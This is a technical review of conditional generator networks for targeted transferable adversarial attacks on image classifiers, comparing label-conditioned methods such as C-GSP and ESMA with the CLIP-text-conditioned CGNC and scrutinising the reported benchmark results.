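# Conditional generators for targeted adversarial attacks: one network for many target classes, and classes it was never trained on

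## Targeted transfer attacks and generators that take the target as an input

An adversarial example is an input, here a photograph, that an attacker has altered so slightly that people see nothing wrong with it, but that a neural network misclassifies. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives the wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. For example, if the attacker wants a photograph of a dog to be classified as "viaduct", then "wolf" counts as a failure. A conditional generator is a neural network that takes the photograph and a description of the target class and returns the change to make to each pixel, so one network can serve many target classes.

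The attacker has one classifier, the surrogate model, and can read all its weights. The classifier under attack, the victim model, is a different network whose weights the attacker cannot see. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses the surrogate to prepare an altered image, then gives it to the victim in the hope that both networks make the same mistake. Success on the surrogate is called a white-box result, and success on a separate victim a black-box result. (Some papers call the victim the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target class.) *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a 2017 contest, distinguishes black-box attackers who may send trial inputs to the victim from those who may not. Work on conditional generators assumes the harder case, with no trial inputs. However, the surrogate and victim have usually both been trained on ImageNet,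 a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, which helps the attacker considerably.

Every experiment sets a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, uses the customary ε of 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 6% of the range. Experiments also measure a targeted success rate, the share of altered images that a model assigns to the chosen class. The denominator differs a little between papers. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate" that divides by only the images that already fool the surrogate, whereas most targeted work divides by all the images attacked.

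### Why attacks on single images seldom carry the target across

The direct method works on one image at a time. It starts from a perturbation δ near zero, computes how the surrogate's loss for target class c changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that lowers the loss, and cuts back whatever exceeds the budget:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x+\delta_t),\,c))\big)$$

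Here f is the surrogate, x is the clean image, and CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that f assigns to class c. The attack repeats the step ten to a few hundred times.

Targeted attacks almost always succeed on the surrogate network used to make them, but other networks usually don't predict the chosen label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, ran the first large test on ImageNet classifiers. They found that untargeted examples transferred readily between networks, while targeted ones made on a single surrogate almost never kept their target label. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, tested MIM, an iterative attack that uses momentum, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Its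 targeted success rate was 99.9% on the surrogate and 1.0% or less on each of six other normally trained networks.

Researchers have proposed several compatible explanations for why targeted attacks transfer poorly. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different classifiers are orthogonal to one another, so the direction that helps on the surrogate carries little information about the victim. An untargeted attack can still succeed because any of 999 wrong classes will do, whereas a targeted attack needs a specific one. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, attribute the problem to reliance on a classifier's boundaries between classes, which differ from model to model.

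*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) suggests that targeted attacks can fail to transfer because networks rely on different parts of an image. An attack that plants traces of a marmoset in one corner fails if the victim detects marmosets from another. The paper tests this idea by planting the target in many blocks of the image at once. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, the share of the victim's attention area also covered by the surrogate's rose from 0.38 to 0.65, and the attack's success rate rose from 0.3% to 16.4%.

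The early results make targeted transfer look harder than it is, however. Targeted attacks need many more steps than untargeted ones. For one pairing of surrogate and victim, *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that the Logit attack succeeds 31.4% of the time after 20 steps, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. The choice of surrogate matters as much. When Zeng and colleagues ran Logit against four victims, its average success was 38.6% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 2.1% with Inception-v3. Inception-v3 was also the surrogate for the 99.9% figure above, so the contrast drawn there shows single-image attacks near their worst.

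### What training over many images changes

A generator replaces the search on each image with a network trained to produce perturbations. The same weights have to work for tens of thousands of photographs, and a pattern that exploits a quirk of one photograph won't help on the others. The network therefore learns patterns that push the classifier toward the target class regardless of the photograph, and these tend to look like the target.

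Yang and colleagues checked this by stretching the perturbations to the full pixel range and feeding them to classifiers without the photographs. Perturbations from a generator trained against Inception-v3 had a mean confidence of 0.46 on DenseNet-201, 0.44 on Inception-v4 and 0.35 on ResNet-152, while MIM's stayed below 0.01. Using a generator only partly solves the overfitting problem, because a generator trained against one surrogate can still overfit to that surrogate, even if it no longer overfits to one image.

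Trained generators are also faster than iterative attacks. An attack of M steps needs M forward and M backward passes through the classifier for every image, while a generator needs one forward pass through itself. Using Inception-v3, Yang and colleagues measured about 15 milliseconds per image for a generator and about 3,900 milliseconds for 300 steps of Logit.

Generators no longer always transfer better than single-image attacks. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, L2T, a single-image method devised for untargeted attacks, had an average success rate of 56.6% over thirteen ordinary and defended models, including the surrogate. The best generator tested, M3D, averaged 46.8%. However, Wang and colleagues warn against comparing different families of attack, and L2T requires gradient computations for every new image.

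### One generator per class, and the bill for 1,000

The first generators for this purpose each served a single target class. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (GAP), by Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), introduced a network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation. Training lowers the cross-entropy between a fixed classifier's output and one chosen label. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), whose method is called CD-AP or CDA, kept this design and trained on paintings, comics or medical scans as well as ordinary photographs. Its main novelty was a loss that compares the classifier's outputs for the altered and clean images. Because the classifier is frozen, the clean-image term in the targeted version does not depend on the generator's weights, so the training signal reduces to ordinary cross-entropy toward the target.

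TTP (Naseer et al.) removes the class label from the loss. It trains the generator to make the surrogate's outputs for altered images close to the surrogate's outputs for real photographs of the target class. It also matches the similarities among the altered images to those among the photographs. Targeted attacks from all three methods transfer far better than the single-image attacks of the time.

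With one generator per target class, an attacker who wants to be able to target any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes must train and store 1,000 generators, and another 1,000 for each additional surrogate model. *Any Target Can be Offense* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports that one TTP generator takes 13.1 hours to train on a single consumer graphics card, so 1,000 would take 13,100 hours, or about a year and a half. The paper's shared network took 20 passes over the data at 6.6 hours each, for a total of 132 hours, or 1% of the time. This comparison assumes that the shared network can target all 1,000 classes, but it was trained on only 200, so the comparison is fair only to the extent that the network works on the other 800.

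### The conditional objective

Sharing one network requires a small change to the mathematics. A per-class generator treats the target c as a constant; a conditional generator takes it as a second input. Writing G for the generator and θ for its weights, Yang and colleagues solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X},\,c\sim\mathcal{C}}\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+G_\theta(x,c)),\,c\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|G_\theta(x,c)\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

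The weights are chosen so that, averaged over random images x and random targets c, the surrogate f gives high probability to c for the perturbed image, with no pixel changed by more than ε. *Dual-Flow* (2025) defines the attacker's goal as making an unseen classifier F, the victim, classify the perturbed image as c. The expression doesn't include F, so training never measures whether the attack meets that goal, and transfer is a hoped-for by-product of success on f.

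In each training step, the program draws a batch of images, 32 in Yang and colleagues' setup, and independently draws a target class for each image. Suppose the target for a photograph of a dog is "viaduct". The program turns "viaduct" into a vector of numbers, the condition, and feeds it to the generator along with the photograph. The generator outputs a perturbation, the program limits it to the budget and adds it to the photograph, and the surrogate classifies the result. If the surrogate assigns "viaduct" a probability of 0.02, the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. The program backpropagates this loss through the surrogate, whose weights stay frozen, and updates the generator's weights.

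On a later pass, the target for the same dog photograph may be "teapot", and the generator has to produce a different pattern from the same pixels. Training does not require the photograph's true label, so unlabelled images suffice. After training, the attacker needs only the generator, not the surrogate.

Published generators keep within the budget in different ways. CD-AP and TTP use clipping. Their generator outputs a whole image, and any pixel that strays beyond the limit goes back to it:

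$$x' = \min\big(x+\epsilon,\ \max(G(x),\,x-\epsilon)\big)$$

When ε is 16 and a pixel has value 100, clipping reduces a generator output of 200 to 116. An output of 180 would also become 116, so the gradient at that pixel is zero and the generator learns nothing from it. Yang and colleagues instead pass the generator's raw output u through the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and set the perturbation to δ = ε·tanh(u). A raw output of 1 then becomes a change of about 12.2, and a raw output of 3 becomes about 15.9. Every change stays within ε and the gradient is never exactly zero, although at u = 3 it is about 1% of its value at u = 0. They credit part of their advantage over CD-AP to this substitution. GAP had scaled down the whole perturbation until its largest entry fit within the bound, so one extreme pixel could weaken the changes to all the others.

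Neither tanh nor rescaling keeps x + δ between 0 and 255, so bright or dark pixels may still need to be clipped. Wang and colleagues warn that several studies evaluate floating-point arrays that an image file could not store, and they recommend saving each altered image as a PNG or JPG before testing it.

### Three test protocols

Most of the evidence on conditional generators comes from three arrangements, and their scores are not interchangeable.

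| Protocol | Targets at test time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 8 classes | Each of 1,000 images attacked toward all 8 classes, 8,000 attacks in all | Transfer when the network has few classes to learn |
| 1,000 classes | Each of 1,000 images attacked toward an assigned target | Coverage of the whole label set |
| 200 known, 800 unseen | Known and unseen classes scored separately | Reach beyond the training targets |

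The first two use a set of 1,000 images prepared for the 2017 contest, each with a true label and an assigned target. The eight-class test compares one conditional generator with eight per-class generators. It takes little compute, but the result depends heavily on which eight classes the tester picked. The 1,000-class protocol avoids that problem but allows very few trials per class. With 1,000 attacks in all, a success rate near 30% has a sampling error of roughly plus or minus three points, so small differences between methods mean little. The protocol also does not require a single network, and Yang and colleagues used 20 generators of 50 classes each. Their average success rate over six victim models was 51.1% on eight classes and 29.1% on 1,000, from the same surrogate.

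Sun and colleagues introduced the third arrangement. They train the generator with 200 ImageNet classes as targets, then use the other 800 as targets at test time. These 800 classes are "unseen" only as targets for the generator, since the surrogate classifier has learned all 1,000. As a baseline, they report that classifiers assign unaltered photographs to the target class about 0.02% of the time, so even a success rate of a few percent on unseen classes is well above chance.

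Researchers still disagree about how much performance is lost when many target classes share one generator. Zeng and colleagues argue that a single generator has limited capacity, so covering all of ImageNet remains resource-intensive. Yang and colleagues split their classes among 20 networks for the same reason. Yet in the eight-class test, their single network beat eight separate CD-AP networks on average, though sharing was not the only difference between the two methods.

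The other question is whether a shared network can target classes it never trained on. A class label is only an index, so an unfamiliar label gives the generator no information about what the class looks like, though a phrase or an example photograph might. Sun and colleagues use photographs, and their attacks targeting unseen classes do transfer to victim models, but they succeed much less often than those targeting known classes. The paper doesn't explain the gap.

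## Describing the target by its class label

For a class that the generator has trained on, a bare index may be all the description it needs. The argument starts from the training loss. When the surrogate classifies an altered image, the cross-entropy toward target c has a simple derivative with respect to each of the surrogate's raw output scores, or logits, z:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i=c]$$

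Here p_i is the probability that the surrogate gives class i, and the last term is 1 for the target class and 0 for all others. If "viaduct" has a probability of 0.02, training pushes its logit up with a strength of 0.98 and pushes every other logit down in proportion to its probability. Backpropagation carries these pushes through the surrogate's layers to the pixels. Only the surrogate's weights provide information about what a viaduct looks like, and a richer description of the target would not change the formula.

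On this view, the generator learns the appearance of each class from the surrogate during training and stores it in its weights. The condition only has to select which class to retrieve, which takes ten bits for 1,000 classes. A one-hot label, a vector with a 1 at the index of the target class and 0 everywhere else, does this without a second model to encode the class. It is also unambiguous, unlike some class names. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine.

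### The first shared networks

In *Once a MAN*, Han, Dong and colleagues (2019) trained one network, the Multi-target Adversarial Network, to target any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. An encoder turns the photograph into a feature map, a stack of C grids (channels) of H by W numbers. They tried two ways of combining the one-hot label with this map. MANc copies the label to every position of the grid, adds the resulting 1,000 channels to the stack, and uses a convolution to reduce the stack to C channels again. MANr passes the label through a small two-layer network that outputs C numbers between 0 and 1, then multiplies each image channel by the corresponding number. In both versions, a decoder with six residual blocks and two upsampling layers produces the altered image.

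Han and colleagues limited the perturbation's Euclidean length (its ℓ2 norm) instead of the largest change to any pixel. Their limit allows a root-mean-square change of 10 out of 255, and single pixels can change by much more, so their scores are not directly comparable with scores at ε = 16.

They attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs toward ten random targets each. White-box success was above 98% for both versions and both surrogates, which is good evidence that an index can select among 1,000 targets, especially since each class received little training. Based on their batch size and number of steps, each class was the target for about 9,000 training images, compared with 3.8 million for a network they trained toward one class. Attacks transferred better to victims that were similar to the surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, MANc succeeded 66.8% of the time on VGG-19, a close relative,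 and 2.5% on ResNet-152. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it succeeded 55.4% of the time on ResNet-101 and 7.6% on VGG-16.

Han and colleagues suspected that ImageNet has too many categories for an attack toward a specific target to transfer. They were discussing networks trained toward a single class, which also transferred poorly between the two families. The single-class version of MANc reached 0.9% from VGG-16 to ResNet-152, so sharing one network among 1,000 targets can't be the whole cause of the poor transfer.

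On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, sharing one network among target classes even helped. Han and colleagues trained one MANr toward a fixed class and another toward random classes, for the same number of steps, and tested both on the fixed class. In transfer from ResNet-32 to VGG-16, the single-class network scored 58.7% and the shared one 67.7%. They conjecture that competition between targets pushes the network toward features that generalise better. The test used one surrogate and ten classes, so it is weak evidence that sharing helps on ImageNet.

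*GAP++* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extends the per-class GAP generator in a similar way. It appends the target label to the feature map after the residual blocks, just before the upsampling layers, so most of the network processes the photograph without the label. For an untargeted attack, it replaces the label with a vector of zeros and trains the network toward the class the classifier gives the lowest probability.

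Mao and colleagues tested GAP++ only on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), and only against the classifier used in training. On MNIST, they tried five target digits. One GAP++ network made the classifier output the target digit between 11.6% and 13.3% of the time, while five separate GAP networks succeeded between 11.5% and 12.5% of the time. These rates are so low for white-box attacks that the comparison is weak evidence. They concede in their conclusion that the method transfers weakly.

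### How C-GSP turns an index into a perturbation

Yang and colleagues made label conditioning work across architectures with the generator they call C-GSP, which some later papers call HGN. It adds a learned step between the label and the image features:

1. The program writes the target class as a one-hot vector of length K, where K is the number of classes the generator serves.
2. A mapping network, made up of a few fully connected layers and a normalisation layer, turns this vector into a list of M numbers, the latent vector w.
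3. An encoder turns the photograph into a feature map of size N × H × W.
4. The program copies w to each of the H × W positions, which gives a block of size M × H × W, and stacks the two blocks into one of size (N + M) × H × W.
5. The remaining residual and upsampling layers turn the stack into a raw output u at the size of the photograph, and the perturbation is ε·tanh(u).

The mapping network trains together with the rest, so nobody chooses what the M numbers mean. Every position receives the same w, so the condition contains no information about where in the image to put anything. The layers after the stacking have to derive the layout from the photograph's features.

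Yang and colleagues also tried replacing the encoder and decoder with BigGAN, a network designed to generate images from random vectors. Its attacks were weak even in the white-box setting, and their usual generator's attacks were also weak when they trained it on random noise instead of photographs. The surrogate may contain everything the generator must learn, but the generator seems to need a large collection of real images to learn it.

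### Is the perturbation a picture of the class?

If the generator has learned what a class looks like, its perturbation should be recognisable without the photograph. Other classifiers did recognise Yang and colleagues' perturbations when these were rescaled to about eight times their original contrast. They gave the target class a mean confidence of 0.35 to 0.46, compared with 0.001 if confidence were spread evenly over 1,000 classes.

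The test doesn't show how much of this recognition remains in an actual attack, where the pattern has an eighth of the contrast and is added to a photograph of something else. To check, Yang and colleagues compared the logits for each altered photograph with the logits for its perturbation alone. The correlations supported the same conclusion as the confidence scores.

They also varied the training images while keeping Inception-v3 as the surrogate. If the patterns came from the training images, a generator trained on comics should produce something different from one trained on photographs. Yang and colleagues found similar class patterns from all three collections they tried, although the attacks did not transfer equally well:

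| Training images | DenseNet-201 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.2 million photographs | 79.9% | 81.9% | 73.2% |
| COCO, 82,000 photographs | 70.3% | 71.3% | 64.1% |
| Comics, 50,000 images | 60.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% |

This is probably the best evidence for the label view. The comics show little of what the target class looks like, yet the attack still succeeds more than 60% of the time, so the appearance must come from the surrogate. Yang and colleagues attribute ImageNet's advantage to its diversity, but the collections also differ in size, and the experiment can't separate the effects of size and content.

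The surrogate encodes the visual features that ImageNet classifiers associate with a class. Yang and colleagues suggest that the patterns transfer to other classifiers because classifiers trained on the same data rely on similar features for each class.

The same design also works when the surrogate has no output for the target. A face recognition model turns each face into a vector, and two faces match if their vectors are close. Yang and colleagues kept the index as the condition but changed the loss to the distance between the altered face's vector and that of a reference photograph of the target person. The index still only selects the target, since information about the person's appearance enters through the photograph used in the loss. With ArcFace as the surrogate and five target people, the attack succeeded on 66.8% of trials against FaceNet and 49.1% against CosFace. DIM, an iterative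 attack that randomly resizes and pads its input at each step, reached 36.1% and 16.4%.

### ESMA: learned class embeddings and dense regions

Gao, Qi and colleagues (2023) present the Easy Sample Matching Attack (ESMA) in *Perturbation Towards Easy Samples Improves Targeted Adversarial Transferability*. ESMA still uses the class label as the condition, but changes what the label retrieves and what the generator aims at. Naseer and colleagues had attributed poor transfer to class boundaries that differ between classifiers. Gao and colleagues look for regions where classifiers agree, and argue that these are where training images of a class lie close together.

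They define the local density around a training image as the number of images of the same class within distance r, divided by the volume of that neighbourhood. Their main theorem compares two classifiers, f₁ and f₂, trained on the same data. If the neighbourhood contains n training images of the class, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\big\|\mathbb{E}[f_1(x)-f_2(x)]\big\|_\infty \le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}\,\log^2 n+\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{n}}\right)+\gamma$$

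The left side is the largest gap between the classifiers' average probabilities for any class, over images of the class in that neighbourhood. K is the number of classes, and γ is the largest difference between the classifiers' average outputs on the n training images. For a fixed neighbourhood size, higher density gives a larger n and a tighter bound, so classifiers should agree more on an image that has been perturbed toward a dense region.

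The theorem indicates a direction, but its bound is too loose to be useful for ImageNet, which has about 1,300 training images per class. Even if one neighbourhood held all of them, √(K/n) would be 0.88 for a classifier with 1,000 outputs, and the logarithm would raise the bound well above 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities. The bound also applies to averages over natural images of the class, whereas an attack produces altered images of other classes.

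Measuring density directly is impractical for images, because points in a space with so many dimensions are all far apart. Gao and colleagues instead look for images that are easy to classify. Random training batches contain more images from dense regions, so the classifier's error falls sooner there, and the difference remains if training stops early. They prove a version of this under assumptions about the loss, including that its only stationary points are global minima and that neighbouring images change the weights in similar directions. For each class, they then choose as anchors the images on which both the loss and its gradient are smallest.

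Gao and colleagues tested the anchors directly on CIFAR-10 in 18 comparisons, using three iterative attacks and three surrogates with two victims each. Attacks aimed at easy anchors did about 1 to 3 percentage points better than attacks aimed at random images of the target class, but only 0.02 to 0.86 points better than attacks using ordinary cross-entropy. *Investigating Deep Watermark Security* (2024) extends the argument to watermarks embedded by neural networks and supports it with the same kind of CIFAR-10 comparison.

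ESMA applies these ideas in two stages. First, Gao and colleagues give each class an embedding, a vector of numbers that stands for its label. They average the surrogate's outputs over the images of each class, then adjust the embeddings until the distances and angles between them match those between the averages. They then freeze the embeddings and train the generator, which adds a transformed copy of the target's embedding inside its residual blocks, whereas C-GSP supplies the target vector once. For each photograph, they draw a target class and one of that class's anchors. The loss is the distance between the surrogate's outputs for the altered photograph and for the anchor.

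Example images of the target therefore shape the training, although at test time the generator again needs only an index. In an ablation with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, success was markedly lower without the pre-trained embeddings, however long training lasted. Random anchors also did worse than easy ones. Pre-training spread the classes out. When Gao and colleagues instead let the generator learn its own embeddings, some classes clustered together, and the arrangement varied greatly between runs, even runs of equal length.

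The evidence that density explains ESMA's success is weaker. Gao and colleagues measured the density of the target class around 450 test images before and after the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted 268 images in the upper half of the scale before the attack and 283 after it, at ε = 16. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ESMA succeeds more than 80% of the time on three of its seven victim models, which is hard to attribute to such a small shift.

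Sharing one generator across classes saved much more storage than training time. For ten target classes, ESMA has 4.40 million parameters, about 18 times fewer than TTP, which needs ten generators of 7.84 million each (78.4 million in total). Training ESMA took 71% to 88% as long as training TTP, depending on the surrogate. The storage advantage would grow with the number of classes if the network could stay the same size, but the experiments did not test more than ten.

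### What an index leaves out

Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) object in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* that a generator conditioned on labels does not use the meaning of the target class. The one-hot vectors of any two classes are √2 apart, so "tabby cat" is as far from "tiger cat" as it is from "viaduct". A mapping network can learn during training that the two cats need similar patterns, but it starts with no information about this.

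For known classes, it is unclear how much the information missing from the label matters. Yang and colleagues found that a generator trained on closely related classes converged and transferred worse than one trained on diverse classes. They measured relatedness by comparing the weights that the surrogate's last layer assigns to each class. Fang and colleagues' objection would explain this result if the generator has to relearn what related classes share. But related targets might also conflict however they are described to the generator, because an image meant to be classified as a tabby must not be classified as a tiger cat. ESMA's results tentatively support the second explanation, since its embeddings helped while moving classes further apart.

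For unseen classes, the objection is decisive. Let A be the first matrix that multiplies the one-hot label, with one column per class. Multiplying A by the label for class c simply picks out column c:

$$A\,\mathbb{1}_c = a_c,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=g\,\mathbb{1}_c^{\top}$$

Here L is the training loss and g is its gradient with respect to the output of the multiplication. The second expression is zero everywhere except in column c, so the gradient from each training example changes only its target's column. If the program never draws "teapot" as a target, the teapot column keeps its random initial values, or shrinks toward zero if the optimiser applies weight decay. The later layers, trained on other classes, will still turn those values into some perturbation, but training has not linked that perturbation to teapots.

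Even if the surrogate recognizes teapots, training can't teach the generator which index stands for an unseen class such as "teapot". Cross-entropy toward a known target depends on the other logits only through the sum of their exponentials, so swapping the surrogate's outputs for two unseen classes, such as "teapot" and "crane", would leave the loss unchanged. Each adversarial image can be classified as at most one class, so with 800 unseen classes, the expected success rate over random assignments of indices to classes is at most 1 in 800, or 0.125%. More training images, a larger generator or a better surrogate would not raise this limit.

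Embeddings like ESMA's could let a generator target classes it was never trained on, because the surrogate's average output for an unseen class would determine where to place that class's embedding before the generator is trained. Gao and colleagues attacked only the ten classes they had trained on, so they did not test whether a generator could use the embedding of an unseen class.

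## Describing the target in words through CLIP

A class name carries some meaning before the generator is trained. "Tabby cat" and "tiger cat" appear in similar captions, so an encoder trained on captions gives them similar vectors. Fang and colleagues argue for using text on this basis. A label-conditioned generator learns about the target only from the surrogate. An encoder trained on captioned pictures is a second source of information about the class, and they expect a generator that uses it to depend less on one classifier's boundaries.

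Their encoder is the text encoder of CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP also has an image encoder, and the two turn phrases and pictures into vectors in a shared space. Training raises the cosine similarity between each picture's vector and its own caption's vector, and lowers it for the other captions in the batch. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) describes how CLIP then classifies pictures without further training. A template turns each class name into a phrase, and the predicted class is the one whose phrase best matches the picture. This works only if the vector for "a photo of a viaduct" reflects something about what viaducts look like.

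### From a phrase to a perturbation

Fang and colleagues call their generator CGNC, for CLIP-guided Generative Network with Cross-attention. CGNC first puts the target's name into the phrase "a photo of a {class}". CLIP's text encoder, whose weights stay fixed, turns the phrase into 512 numbers, and a small network called the purifier reduces these to 16. Each of the purifier's few blocks combines a fully connected layer with spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch its input. Fang and colleagues argue that CLIP's vector is a generic description of the class and needs adapting to the task.

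The program then stacks the 16 numbers onto the photograph's feature map as extra channels, as C-GSP does with its latent vector. C-GSP does this once, whereas CGNC shrinks the combined map, stacks the same 16 channels onto it again, and repeats this several times before the decoder begins.

The decoder also receives the original 512 numbers, through two cross-attention layers. Writing z for the decoder's features and e for the text embedding, each layer computes

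$$Q=zW_q,\quad K=eW_k,\quad V=eW_v,\qquad \mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The three W matrices are learned, and d is the length of each query and key. The queries Q come from the photograph, and the keys K and values V come from the phrase. Cross-attention scores each query against every key, converts each query's scores into weights that sum to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values. With a long caption, the weights can favor different words for different parts of the picture.

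However, CGNC has only one vector for the whole phrase, so each photograph has one key and one value. A softmax over a single score s is exp(s)/exp(s), which is always 1. The output is therefore eW_v for every query, and the layer can't put a sea lion's head in one place and its flippers in another. What it does is give the decoder a second learned summary of the text, one that has not passed through the 16-number reduction. (Taken literally, the matrix sizes in the paper would let a photograph draw on the targets of other photographs in the same training batch. For an attack on a single photograph, the result is the same.)

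Fang and colleagues use the same loss as C-GSP but also train on a randomly augmented copy of each photograph. CLIP adds almost no computation to an attack, because the attacker can compute each class's embedding once and store it.

The perturbations for "a photo of a sea lion" contain patterns that look like the animal. Fang and colleagues also repeated the test of classifying stretched perturbations without the photographs. Three victim models gave the target class higher mean confidence with CGNC's perturbations than with C-GSP's.

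### Do the words or the network do the work?

CGNC differs from C-GSP in several ways, so its better results could have causes other than text. Fang and colleagues trained reduced versions of CGNC with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and eight target classes. Four of these versions combine text or one-hot labels with the presence or absence of cross-attention:

| Condition | Cross-attention | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-201 | Average |
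|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | No | 56.6% | 51.1% | 47.4% | 74.7% | 57.4% |
| Text | No | 56.6% | 54.3% | 49.7% | 76.0% | 59.2% |
| One-hot label | Yes | 50.6% | 50.5% | 44.6% | 73.4% | 54.7% |
| Text | Yes | 63.4% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 82.7% | 65.4% |

Replacing labels with text helps mainly in combination with cross-attention. The replacement gains 1.7 points on average without cross-attention, and almost nothing on VGG-16, but 10.7 points with it. Adding cross-attention raises the text version by 6.3 points and lowers the label version by 2.7. Fang and colleagues ran these comparisons with only one surrogate and report no repeated training runs, so the 1.7-point difference could be noise.

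The results depend heavily on how the text enters the network. When Fang and colleagues removed the stacked channels, so that text entered only through cross-attention, the average was 61.5%. When they removed the purifier, it was 53.2%, which is worse than using labels without cross-attention.

The reason text helps is less clear. Suppose there are eight target classes with linearly independent text embeddings. Some matrix W_v can then map these embeddings to any eight output vectors. A one-hot label selects a row of W_v, so labels can also produce any eight vectors. For these known classes, the layer can therefore produce the same outputs from labels as from text, and the difference must come from training.

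One possible cause is that text makes the classes learn together. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output for target c. One step of plain gradient descent, with step size η, changes the output for another class c′ by

$$\Delta(e_{c'}W_v)=-\eta\,(e_{c'}\cdot e_c)\,g$$

The dot product of two different one-hot labels is 0, so each example changes only its own target's output, as in C-GSP's first layer. Text embeddings of phrases that share the words "a photo of a" tend to have a large positive dot product, so each example changes the outputs for all the classes. This could help the network learn what the eight targets have in common.

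By the same equation, training also changes the output for classes never used as targets. Fang and colleagues report attacks only toward classes that CGNC was trained on, so their results don't show whether that change is useful.

This explanation doesn't depend on what the words mean, since eight arbitrary vectors with a large shared component would spread learning in the same way. A test of whether meaning matters would be to give each class a fixed random vector of 512 numbers, or to swap the names so that "a photo of a teapot" stood for viaducts. If CGNC did equally well, the meaning of the words would not be what helps. Fang and colleagues report neither test. Their label version may also have been at a disadvantage, since adding cross-attention made it worse and they do not mention tuning the network separately for labels.

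CGNC may also be unable to use much of the information about appearance in CLIP, because its generator never uses CLIP's image encoder. To turn the text vector for "sea lion" into whiskers and flippers, the generator must learn how CLIP's text space relates to pixels from the surrogate's feedback, with only eight phrases as examples. The embedding may therefore serve mostly to identify the class, as an ordinary label would.

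Changes unrelated to text account for more than half of CGNC's advantage over C-GSP in this setting. Yang and colleagues reported an average of 47.4% for C-GSP on the same four victims. CGNC with one-hot labels and no cross-attention reaches 57.4%, a gain of 10 points, and text and cross-attention together add another 8. Possible causes of the first 10 points include the repeated stacking, the augmented photographs and a learning rate ten times higher. The C-GSP and CGNC figures come from different papers, so differences in testing may also account for some of the gain.

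Changing the network and its training can also produce large gains while the text stays fixed. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts CGNC's CLIP embeddings into its own generator, which has a different fusion module and hides random blocks of the perturbation during training. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, average success on six victims rose from CGNC's 52.8% to 62.7%. With ResNet-152, it rose only from 58.4% to 59.9%. The gain with Inception-v3 is about as large as the gain from text in the full CGNC network, although that gain was measured with a different surrogate.

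### How far CGNC beats C-GSP

Fang and colleagues report that CGNC beats C-GSP by an average of 10.08 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 17.88 points with ResNet-152. Most of the C-GSP figures they use match those in Yang and colleagues' paper, but the figures for Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 are much lower than the originals with both surrogates. Fang and colleagues don't explain why.

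The table below gives the results with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The rerun columns come from a second experiment, in which Fang and colleagues tested both generators on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images instead of the usual 1,000.

| Victim | C-GSP, original paper | C-GSP, CGNC paper | CGNC | C-GSP, rerun | CGNC, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 66.9% | 46.6% | 59.4% | 45.3% | 57.8% |
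| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 66.6% | 36.7% | 48.1% | 36.0% | 46.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 41.6% | 41.6% | 42.5% | 36.7% | 44.1% |
| DenseNet | 46.4% | 46.4% | 63.0% | 57.3% | 65.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 40.0% | 40.0% | 51.3% | 41.9% | 53.4% |
| VGG-16 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 52.5% | 48.5% | 56.3% |
| Average | 51.08% | 42.72% | 52.80% | 44.29% | 54.06% |

With the original C-GSP figures, CGNC's lead shrinks from 10.08 points to 1.72, and C-GSP does better on both disputed victims. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the lead shrinks from 17.88 points to 11.37. *Dual-Flow* and Liu, Peng and colleagues both use the original figures, so their comparisons show a much smaller improvement over C-GSP than Fang and colleagues report.

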